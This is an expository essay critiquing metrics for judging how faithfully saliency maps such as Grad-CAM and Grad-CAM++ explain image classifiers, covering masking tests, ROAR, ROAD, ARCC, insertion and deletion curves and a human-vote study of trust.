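Redundant evidence is probably common in real photographs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour and trained new networks on the altered images. These networks classified 63.53% of altered images correctly, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on intact photographs. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently contained most of the information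 needed to classify the images.

Softmax can also hide redundancy. Suppose each dog adds 6 to the raw score for "boxer", and the only rival class has a score of 2. Confidence is 0.982 with one dog and 0.99995 with two. The second dog supplies half the raw score but adds less than 2 percentage points of confidence.

The map of both dogs passes both tests, but so would a map that highlighted the whole photograph. Passing both is good evidence of faithfulness only if the map also leaves out regions that make no difference to the model's output.

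### How other metrics divide the work

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two tests into a pair of scores for text classifiers, where an explanation is a set of highlighted words. With m for the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted, the scores are:

sufficiency = m(full text) − m(highlighted words only)

comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without the highlighted words)

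A lower sufficiency score is better, and the score falls below zero when confidence rises on the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence drops when those words are removed, so a higher score is better.

For images, the sufficiency score is Y − O. Average drop, confidence increase and win percentage all depend on this difference, so they test sufficiency. None of them measures what happens when the highlighted region is removed.

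Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. In one task, DeYoung and colleagues had a network judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ranked words by the network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes when the network combines them, and compared this with a random ranking. Attention did slightly better on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487), so a paper that reported only sufficiency would have ranked attention below random.

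Deletion and insertion apply the same two tests over a range of pixel counts. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, while insertion starts with an empty image and restores them first. Plotting the confidence after each step gives a curve. A good map has a small area under its deletion curve, which tests necessity, and a large area under its insertion curve, which tests sufficiency. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first is equivalent to running insertion backwards, provided the fill value is the same.

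*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), for example, combines the results by subtracting the area for removing the most important patches first from the area for removing the least important first. On ImageNet, its new method, BiCAM, scored 0.382 and a rival, AGCAM, scored 0.369. The combined score doesn't show that AGCAM did slightly better on necessity, which is tested by removing the most important patches first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better).

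A curve can also test the order of the pixels inside a region, which a single masked image barely does. Suppose two maps both select a boxer's face and a patch of lawn, but one ranks the face first and the other ranks the lawn first. If the mask shows both patches at full brightness, the masked images are identical and give the same confidence, perhaps 0.75. With insertion, the confidences differ at the first step, when one map shows only the face (0.70) and the other only the lawn (0.05).

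A graded mask reflects the weights because it darkens the lower-ranked patch. But the network may still recognise a face at half brightness, and a single value of O can't show which visible pixels kept the confidence high.

### Lost evidence and the reaction to masking

All these tests use altered images, so they also assume that masking only removes evidence. But a mostly black photograph is an off-distribution input. Some of a fall in confidence may come from the network's reaction to the black areas rather than from lost evidence, and O doesn't separate the two.

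In Hooker and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of images correctly when a random 90% of their pixels were missing, whereas networks retrained on such images managed 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

The gap is probably smaller for maps like Grad-CAM's because they hide whole regions, which removes more information than hiding scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared the two on photographs of birds, retraining the network each time. With 90% of the image missing, accuracy was 61.95% after random pixels were removed and 5.33% after one random rectangle was. If a smooth map hides most of a bird, much of the loss of confidence may therefore come from the missing information.

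A model's reaction to masking can make a useless ranking of features look good. Hooker and colleagues created artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. As they replaced the uninformative features, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, as it would if important features had been ranked first. When they retrained the model after each replacement, accuracy stayed level until they had replaced 75% of the features, all of them uninformative.

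The outline of a mask can also reveal the class, since a blacked-out area shaped like a bird is still evidence of a bird. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on masks alone, which showed which pixels an explanation method had selected but not their colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs may rely much less on such outlines, but they could still affect its confidence.

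### ROAR: retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to make masked images familiar to the network. Hooker and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat with a larger share removed.

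The faster the accuracy falls, the better the score. ROAR is therefore a necessity test, like deletion.

Hooker and colleagues applied the retraining test to ImageNet and to bird and food photographs. Three popular methods that score individual pixels (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than a random ranking, and often worse. All three had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. Two methods that combine results from many noisy copies of an image, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM.

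They also tried the reverse, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and retraining the network on those. The methods' scores were then much closer together. Average drop and confidence increase also keep the highlighted region, so this result suggests they may distinguish poorly between methods, although neither involves retraining.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. The full set of experiments required training five networks on each of 540 altered data sets, or 2,700 training runs.

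A more basic objection is that the retrained network isn't the one that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. A result in which accuracy does *not* fall is harder to interpret. Suppose the original network recognises boxers by their faces, so a faithful map marks the faces and they are removed. The new network can learn to use the legs instead, so its accuracy barely changes and the faithful map gets a poor score.

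Hooker and colleagues suggest removing pixels in stages and looking for a sudden fall, which would show when the last of a set of redundant features had been removed. This helps if the map ranks all the redundant features highly. But if the original network never used the legs, a faithful map would rank them low, so the staged removal wouldn't help much.

ROAR can also give a high score to a map that contains no information about the network. Song and colleagues prove this with an image of two pixels, where only the first determines the correct label. A map that always marks the first pixel is right about the data and gets a perfect ROAR score, whichever pixel the network relies on.

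They found a similar problem in real images. They smoothed existing maps with filters that used only the map itself, so the filters could not add information about the network. A Gaussian blur still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each bright spot to its neighbours improved it in 74. Some improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive. But when ROAR ranks a smooth map above a grainy one, the smoothness may be part of the reason.

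### ROAD: filling from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues developed ROAD ("remove and debias") to make missing pixels harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

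The method follows from an analysis of how much an altered image reveals about its class. With C for the class, M for the mask, x′ for the altered image and I for shared information, measured in bits,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. With a constant fill, anyone can work out the mask from the altered image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

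Suppose a model must tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map leads to the whole object being removed. The background contains no information about the side, but the position of the black hole still does. The formula gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all that is needed to choose between two classes, so retraining would score the map as if it had removed nothing useful. ROAD makes the hole harder to find, so the third term roughly cancels the second.

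This made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least important first. With a constant fill and retraining, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's fill, the correlation was 0.61. One version of Integrated Gradients, which had been the best of its family in one test and the worst in the other, now came first in both.

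Sufficiency and necessity scores can disagree for good reasons, as in the example of the two dogs, and Rong and colleagues don't consider perfect agreement desirable. But their result suggests that much of the disagreement in earlier comparisons came from the shape of the mask and the values used to fill it.

ROAD also makes retraining largely unnecessary. With its fill, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. With a constant fill, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes with ROAR to 33 seconds.

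Song and colleagues still found a preference for smooth maps when they repeated their test with ROAD. Blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Filling a large hole from its edges also produces a featureless patch unlike most real photographs, so ROAD is probably less convincing when a mask hides most of the image.

### Does the original network's reaction count?

Simple masking can reasonably be defended against these alternatives. ROAR tests a retrained network, and ROAD gives the original network estimated pixels in place of the removed ones. Average drop and confidence increase measure how the deployed network responds to a partly black image, which someone whose camera might be partly covered could need to know.

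This defence is right about O. If the network gives a masked image 0.72, results from a retrained network can't make that figure wrong. But a saliency map is supposed to explain the decision on the original photograph, which had no black areas. Drawing conclusions about that decision from O assumes that the network treats the visible pixels in much the same way in both images. Hooker and colleagues' results show that this assumption can fail badly.

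A comparison between methods could still be fair if the reaction to masking lowered confidence by the same amount for each method. This is unlikely when the methods' maps differ in area, brightness and outline.

### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the way pixels are removed matters, using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They kept 116 of their 1,022 single-breast scans for testing. Starting with the full scan, they removed patches in the order each explanation method gave and recorded the network's confidence.

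Three of their removal strategies filled a patch with a constant value: black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The black and white values were outside the range of the test scans. The fourth strategy, attention masking, needs no fill value. A vision transformer repeatedly exchanges information between patches, and attention masking excludes the removed patches from this exchange.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of the methods and for a random order. Lower is better.

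| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as the random order, probably because a few black patches anywhere were enough to wipe out the prediction. The random order's 0.355 is close to 1/3, the average confidence we would expect over three classes if the output no longer depended on the scan. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by 0.176.

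Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation under fixed fills to off-distribution artefacts. This fits the results for black patches, but white patches were also outside the normal range, and Grad-CAM was clearly better than random with them. A fill's distance from the training images therefore can't be the whole explanation.

They also conclude that rankings depend strongly on the protocol, but their deletion results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with all four removal strategies. The order of those two changed, but they never differed by more than 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlapped. The removal strategy had a much larger effect on how far the methods were ahead of random.

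The gaps between methods also differed between deletion and insertion. With attention masking, Grad-SAM and HiResCAM scored almost the same on deletion, but HiResCAM did better on insertion (0.583 against 0.525, where higher is better). Part of Grad-CAM's success came from explaining a particular class. When Poolpol and colleagues combined its maps for all three classes into one, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random.

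The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue, fairly, that faithfulness concerns what a model has learned, whether or not its predictions are correct. They also accept that the ranking of methods might differ on a stronger classifier.

They advise using attention masking for vision transformers and note that it is not yet common in medical imaging. Other recent work still uses various fills. *What Helps—and What Hurts* sets removed patches to zero, while *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses the median colour of the training images to limit artefacts.

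Elisha and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of fill may matter less for comparing methods. They tested ten methods on four types of network with a black fill, then tried blur, noise and other fills, and report that the trends stayed the same. This is compatible with the breast MRI results, where the same two methods still scored highest. But agreement between fills doesn't rule out an error they all share, such as one caused by information in the mask's outline.

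Attention masking may not remove that error either, because the remaining patches keep their positions and could still reveal the shape of the gap. It also can't be used on purely convolutional networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which have no attention between patches to block. Most published average drops and confidence increases for Grad-CAM and its successors come from such networks.

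## Tests of the scores where the right answer is known

Researchers can test a metric on images where they already know which pixels the classifier must have relied on. A good metric should give its best scores to the maps that mark those pixels. This test is more direct than comparing metrics with one another, because a comparison can show that metrics disagree but not which of them is right.

The right answer is rarely known for ordinary photographs, because an outline of the object doesn't show whether the network used the object. Researchers therefore make artificial images in which only one region is related to the class. They train a classifier on these images and treat that region as the right answer.

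The method assumes that a highly accurate classifier must use the informative region. Suppose there are six equally common classes and every background is equally likely to appear with each. A classifier that used only the background would be right about 17% of the time, so one that is right 99% of the time must use the region. But its accuracy doesn't show which part of the region it uses, and the background could still affect its confidence in a particular image, for example if something there resembles another class.

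Another option is to design the network so that the right answer is known. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) arranges several images in a grid and gives each its own classification head, the final part of the network, which produces the class scores. Each head's scores depend only on its own image, so a map explaining those scores is wrong if it highlights any other image, however accurate the network is. We therefore know which image a head used, but not which pixels within it.

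### Shapes on Where's Waldo? backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues used the first approach to test the metrics themselves. Each image shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle, which makes six classes. The shapes have random colours, sizes, angles and positions, and the backgrounds are crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in the training images. Four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny) reached about 99% accuracy on the test images.

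They then drew maps with ten methods. Five combine feature maps, including Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, and the other five include Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of an image. To measure how well each map matched the shape, they used cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ (map × region) / (√Σ map² × √Σ region²)

It is 1 when the map and the region have the same pattern of weights and 0 when they don't overlap.

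This measure can give the same score to very different maps. For a shape of 400 pixels, a map that gives full weight to 100 of those pixels and none to the rest of the image has a similarity of 100 / (10 × 20) = 0.5. A map that gives full weight to the whole shape and 1,200 background pixels also scores 400 / (40 × 20) = 0.5. Yet the first map could be perfectly faithful, because a network might recognise a triangle by its corners alone. The measure is good at detecting maps that miss the shape altogether but less reliable for choosing between maps that mark different parts of it.

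Domeniconi and colleagues also ran the ten methods on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023. Researchers can remove parts of these birds and measure how the classifier responds. The FunnyBirds score is the average of three results:

- *completeness*, how well the map captures the parts that the prediction needs;
- *correctness*, how closely the importance the map gives each part matches the change in the model's output when that part is removed;
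- *contrastivity*, whether the map moves to the right parts when the class to explain changes.

Unlike the similarity measure, this score doesn't assume that the network uses the whole object. But it depends on how the network responds to images with missing parts, so it could favour metrics that also remove the highlighted pixels.

### Average drop came last

For each metric, Domeniconi and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation with the two reference scores. The correlation is 1 if two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Average drop had the lowest correlation of all the metrics on both the shapes and the birds. ROAD, which fills in removed pixels using their neighbours, had a higher correlation on both.

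The formula for average drop in their paper divides the loss by O instead of Y. Taken literally, the formula would make a fall from 0.80 to 0.10 a drop of 700%, and a few such images could badly distort a correlation. The O is probably a misprint, since their formula for ADCC subtracts the drop from 1, which would make little sense with drops above 100%. Their code should show which version they used.

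A second reason for caution is that they took the feature-map methods' maps from the end of each network's shallowest stage. Most published average drops for such methods are computed on maps from the last convolutional layer, which are smoother and relate more closely to the class. Average drop might be better or worse at ranking those maps.

### The half-valued map and ARCC

Domeniconi and colleagues also tested three trivial maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the same kinds of network. One gives every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1. Another, like Fake-CAM, has a weight of 1 everywhere except for a single 0. The third, HalfCAM, has a weight of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Those two pixels keep min–max scaling from changing the rest of the map. They also make the map vary, since its correlation with another map would otherwise be undefined.

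HalfCAM simply shows the classifier a darker photograph. Its average drop was comparable to those of real methods, and so was its ADCC, the combined score that was supposed to catch trivial maps by penalising their size. HalfCAM's complexity is only about 0.5, compared with almost 1 for Fake-CAM, and both maps have perfect coherency. If darkening the photographs caused an average drop of 10%, for example, HalfCAM's ADCC would be

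3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) ≈ 0.73

That would be well above the 53.52% that Poppi and colleagues reported for Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

Their replacement, ARCC, keeps coherency and complexity but uses ROAD in place of average drop:

ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

This version of ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. At each level, it subtracts the confidence after removing the most important pixels from the confidence after removing the least important. The score is the average of the four differences, so higher is better. HalfCAM gives nearly all pixels the same weight, so it has no meaningful order and the difference should be close to zero. If its ROAD score were 0.05, its ARCC would be about 0.13. In the experiment, all three trivial maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

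ROAD alone would have caught them. Domeniconi and colleagues added the other two parts of ARCC because ROAD uses only the map's ranking of the pixels. To illustrate this, they raised every weight in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which turns a weight of 0.1 into 0.75 and makes most of the map bright. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Average drop would probably have improved, since the masked image would be closer to the original photograph.

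ARCC had the highest correlation with the right answer on the shapes, but on FunnyBirds it was no better than ROAD. The shapes may have favoured ARCC because some are very small, and a score that penalises large maps will often be correct for those. Like ADCC, ARCC would be less reliable when the network used a large area.

The paper then uses ARCC to evaluate its own method, RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from several layers together. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every layer, so the combined map tends to have less total weight, which directly raises ARCC. On ResNet-18, RefineCAM raised Grad-CAM++'s ARCC from 0.37 to 0.51 when both used the shallowest layer. Some of this gain could come from the lower total weight, and reporting ROAD separately would show how much.

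### How far the result applies to the two counts

Domeniconi and colleagues did not test win percentage or confidence increase. Both metrics use the same two confidences as average drop, but their result doesn't apply equally to each metric.

It applies most directly to win percentage, because the method with the smaller drop on an image wins that image. A map with an undeservedly small drop can therefore get an undeserved win.

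However, a metric can have a poor correlation with the right answer and still pick the better map on each image. In this made-up example, two methods draw maps for a large shape and a very small one:

| Image | Similarity, A | Similarity, B | Drop, A | Drop, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shape | 0.80 | 0.70 | 50% | 60% |
| Small shape | 0.30 | 0.20 | 5% | 10% |

Both maps of the small shape include a lot of background, so their similarity is low, but they show the whole shape, so confidence drops only a little. Across the four maps, larger drops go with better matches, so average drop would seem to favor less accurate maps. Yet on each image, A has the more accurate map and wins. Domeniconi and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the correlations across individual images or across each method's averages, so it isn't clear how much this affects their result.

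A simple test of win percentage on the same data is to count how often the map that keeps more confidence is also closer to the known region. Random guessing would be right half the time. A metric that was right on 55% of pairs would be of little use for choosing a map for one image, but one that was right on 90% would be a good guide even if its correlation across images was low.

The shapes would be a poor test of confidence increase, because networks that classify 99% of them correctly are probably already very confident. Fake-CAM's results are better evidence against this metric than anything in this experiment.

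### Consistency from image to image

Metrics can also be tested for reliability when no one knows the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020) took this idea from psychological testing. Just as an exam should rank candidates in much the same order whoever marks it, a good metric should arguably rank explanation methods in much the same order from image to image. The paper also checked whether different metrics agreed. It concluded that the metrics it examined could be too unreliable for their rankings of methods to be trusted.

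Consistency matters for a win rate because the win rate is itself a measure of how far the images agree. If a method wins a share p of the images and there are no ties, the chance that two randomly chosen images have the same winner is

p² + (1 − p)²

Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on 60.51% of ImageNet images with ResNet-50. Two randomly chosen images would therefore have the same winner about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if coin tosses decided the winners. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ won on 70.72% of images, so two images would have the same winner about 59% of the time. The result on one image is therefore a poor guide to the result on another, even when the overall lead is far too large to be chance.

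This inconsistency may arise because Grad-CAM++ is more faithful on some kinds of photograph than on others, in which case users would want to know which kinds. Or the winner on each image may depend on arbitrary details of the masking. Rerunning the comparison with a different fill value would help to separate these explanations. Suppose a method wins 60% of images with a black fill and 60% with a grey one. If the winner is the same in both runs for 95% of the images, the differences between images are stable. If it is the same for only 52%, which is what two unrelated sets of results would give, the individual wins are mostly noise.

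Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, applied a similar check to insertion and deletion on ImageNet photographs. They varied the fill value and tried altering small squares instead of single pixels. With ResNet-50, the rank correlations between the four main versions of each test ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for insertion and from 0.87 to 0.97 for deletion. They concluded that the settings affect the scores but have only a limited effect on the ranking of maps.

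These correlations may overstate how consistent the comparisons between methods are. An image that starts with high confidence tends to have a large area under its curve whatever the settings, so scores can correlate across images even if the settings change which of two methods scores better on each image.

The same effect complicates another of their results. For every method they tested, images that did well on insertion tended to do badly on deletion, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.72. Vandersmissen and Oramas infer that the two tests use opposing criteria for a good map, but differences in starting confidence could also produce this pattern. Suppose two photographs have equally good maps but start with confidences of 0.90 and 0.30. If the area under each insertion curve is 70% of the starting confidence and the area under each deletion curve is 20%, the first photograph scores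 0.63 and 0.18, and the second 0.21 and 0.06. The first then looks better on insertion and worse on deletion, even though the maps are equally good. A win rate avoids this problem by comparing methods on the same image.

### Whether the ranking changes with the metric

Comparing the methods' average scores also removes most of this effect, because every method gets the same images. Vandersmissen and Oramas report these results for ResNet-50:

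| Method | Average drop | Confidence increase | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 14.02% | 43.90% | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.96% | 41.51% | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 |
| TAME | 27.45% | 35.93% | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.206 |
| AdaSISE | 47.05% | 20.04% | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.166 |
| LRP | 66.26% | 9.40% | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 |
| Occlusion | 94.77% | 2.68% | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 |
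| Integrated Gradients | 96.85% | 1.81% | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| SmoothGrad | 96.99% | 1.67% | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 |

(Higher is better for confidence increase and insertion. This version of ROAD removes only the most important pixels, so lower is better.)

Average drop and confidence increase rank all eight methods in the same order. Insertion, which also tests sufficiency, gives nearly the same ranking. Deletion largely reverses it, with a rank correlation of −0.74 between average drop and deletion. Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score and the second-worst average drop, so a researcher could honestly present it as one of the best methods or one of the worst, depending on which metric they reported.

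Much of this conflict may come from how each test treats scattered pixels, rather than from the difference between sufficiency and necessity. ROAD also tests necessity, yet its ranking has a correlation of +0.74 with average drop. (Vandersmissen and Oramas write that gradient-based methods did better on ROAD, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have the two worst ROAD scores in their results.) Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad mark many separate points. Deletion replaces those points with a constant, which can disrupt the network badly and so give a good score. ROAD can estimate an isolated missing pixel quite well from its neighbours, so little is lost and the score is poor. Under average drop, the masked image is mostly black with bright specks.

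To test the effect of this sparseness, Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps. The average drop for Integrated Gradients fell from 96.85% to 44.99% and its confidence increase rose from 1.81% to 21.88%, which put it ahead of AdaSISE on both metrics. Its deletion score worsened from 0.059 to 0.134. Blurring adds no information about the network, so the change in average drop mainly shows how much the score depends on the form of a map. The unblurred map might have marked the right area, but in a form that the masking test couldn't use.

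They also tried average drop with a mask that keeps the highest-scoring half of the pixels at full brightness and hides the rest. With the usual graded mask, average drop's correlation with insertion across images ranged from −0.35 to 0.24, depending on the method. With the all-or-nothing mask, it was positive for all eight methods but never above 0.27. They prefer the all-or-nothing mask because multiplying by graded weights can change an image's colours in unexpected ways.

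A newer benchmark found similar conflicts between insertion and deletion. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical data sets. It did not include average drop or either of the counts. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM came first on insertion (0.630) and last on deletion (0.165). Guided Integrated Gradients came first on deletion (0.038) and seventh on insertion (0.279). Across all 11 methods, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.15.

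On deletion, Grad-CAM also did much worse than a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random directions, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound. That version scored 0.082, about half of Grad-CAM's 0.165, but it came last on insertion, at 0.149. A reader who saw only the deletion scores might conclude that Grad-CAM's maps were worse than nearly random ones, although the insertion scores favor Grad-CAM.

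The conflict is smaller on some networks. With a vision transformer, Grad-CAM was again first on insertion (0.525) but fourth on deletion (0.138). With CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, Grad-CAM was second on insertion and last on deletion.

Averaging the rankings doesn't resolve such conflicts. According to the raw scores in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM ranked 1, 11, 1, 1, 3 and 10 on the six metrics with ResNet-50, an average of 4.5. (The main paper gives 2.67, which doesn't match those scores.) Three of the four best-ranked methods in the supplement have average ranks within one place of each other, but their strengths are very different. Guided Backpropagation comes first with an average of 3.83, although it is fifth on insertion and fourth on deletion, and changing which metrics are averaged could easily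 put Grad-CAM ahead of it.

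## What people's votes for a map say about trust

Insertion, deletion and average drop all measure how a classifier responds to altered images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran a separate study of how people respond to the maps, to assess what they called human trust.

The study used VGG-16 and all 250 ImageNet validation photographs from five classes. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning saw each photograph with its class name and two unlabelled explanation maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from Grad-CAM++. They picked the map that they felt "best described the object in the image", or answered "same". Elsewhere in the paper, "explanation map" means the masked image, so people probably judged the same kind of picture that the classifier received.

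Each photograph was worth a total of 1 point, divided in proportion to the 13 votes. If 5 people chose Grad-CAM++, 4 chose Grad-CAM and 4 answered "same", the scores were 5/13 = 0.38, 4/13 = 0.31 and 0.31. The totals over all the photographs were:

| Answer | Score out of 250 | Votes out of 3,250 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 109.69 | 1,426 | 43.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.08 | 729 | 22.4% |
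| Same | 84.23 | 1,095 | 33.7% |

(The vote counts are the scores multiplied by 13.)

Excluding the "same" answers, Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 / (109.69 + 56.08), or about 66% of the score. This is a win percentage decided by people's choices instead of the classifier's confidence, and it has the same weaknesses as the automatic version: splitting the "same" votes evenly between the two methods would lower it to 61%, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Because it is a share of all votes, it also doesn't show for how many photographs most people preferred Grad-CAM++.

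The 3,250 votes are not independent either, because each person voted 250 times. A safer calculation would treat each person as one observation. At least 11 of the 13 people would then have to favour Grad-CAM++ for the result to pass the usual 0.05 threshold in a sign test. They may well have, but the paper doesn't give each person's votes.

The 66% is close to the 70.72% of ImageNet images on which Grad-CAM++ kept more of the same network's confidence, but this doesn't show that people preferred Grad-CAM++ on the same photographs where it kept more confidence. Suppose that, in one set of photographs, people preferred it on 66% and it kept more confidence on 71%. The two results would agree on 57% of the photographs if they were unrelated, and could agree on anywhere from 37% to 95% depending on how they overlapped. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't report the actual agreement.

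### From a preference to trust

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the result strong evidence that Grad-CAM++ helps people see where the object is, "and thus invokes greater trust in the model". The votes support the claim about seeing the object, but whether they support the claim about trust depends on what trust is.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) say that a person trusts a model if they believe it can do some specific thing, such as name the right breed of dog, and accept the risk that it might fail. If the person sees no risk, there is no trust to measure. A model is trustworthy if it can actually do that thing.

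Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One way to check is to make the model worse and see whether people trust it less. Jacovi and colleagues describe users who trust a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so these users may be right. Their trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change. Distrust can also be warranted, and is the right response to a model that can't do its job.

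*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) defines reliance as behaviour that follows a system's advice, which is separate from what people believe about the system. People can trust a system without relying on it. The paper cites an experiment in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Jacovi and colleagues instead use "reliance" for trust in things without intentions, such as a stool.

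The people who voted on the Grad-CAM++ maps had no reason to rely on the VGG-16 classifier. They could see the object and already knew its class, and they had nothing to lose if the classifier was wrong. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

Both maps also explained the same network's decision on the same photograph, so people can't have chosen one over the other because of a difference in the classifier's reliability. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that when one explanation technique produces more trust than another, the result is meaningless unless we know how trustworthy the model is.

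We know roughly how reliable VGG-16 was on these photographs only because Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose five classes that it classified very accurately, each with an F1 score above 0.94. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images labelled "boxer" that show boxers) and recall (the share of boxers that get the label). With 50 photographs per class, a score above 0.94 allows at most five misses in each, so VGG-16 was right on at least 225 of the 250.

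More trust was therefore nearly always appropriate, and a map that made every prediction look convincing would have scored well. The study could not show whether either method lowers trust when the classifier is wrong. This matters because a review of 68 user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that saliency maps led people to infer that a model was right even when it was wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) similarly argues that hospitals need a signal that a particular prediction is probably wrong, not just a map that looks right.

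### Maps that should lower trust

The voting question also puts faithful maps of bad models at a disadvantage. For the network that recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water, but people would probably vote for one that highlights the hull. Chattopadhyay and colleagues raised a similar objection to human judgements when they introduced their automatic scores.

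A map that highlights the water can still be very useful, because it can show people a flaw in the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this with a deliberately badly trained classifier. It labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and in the other two it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw LIME explanations, which marked the snow.

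Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. But the drop in trust was the right outcome, and the explanations that caused it would probably do badly in a vote on which explanation best described the animal.

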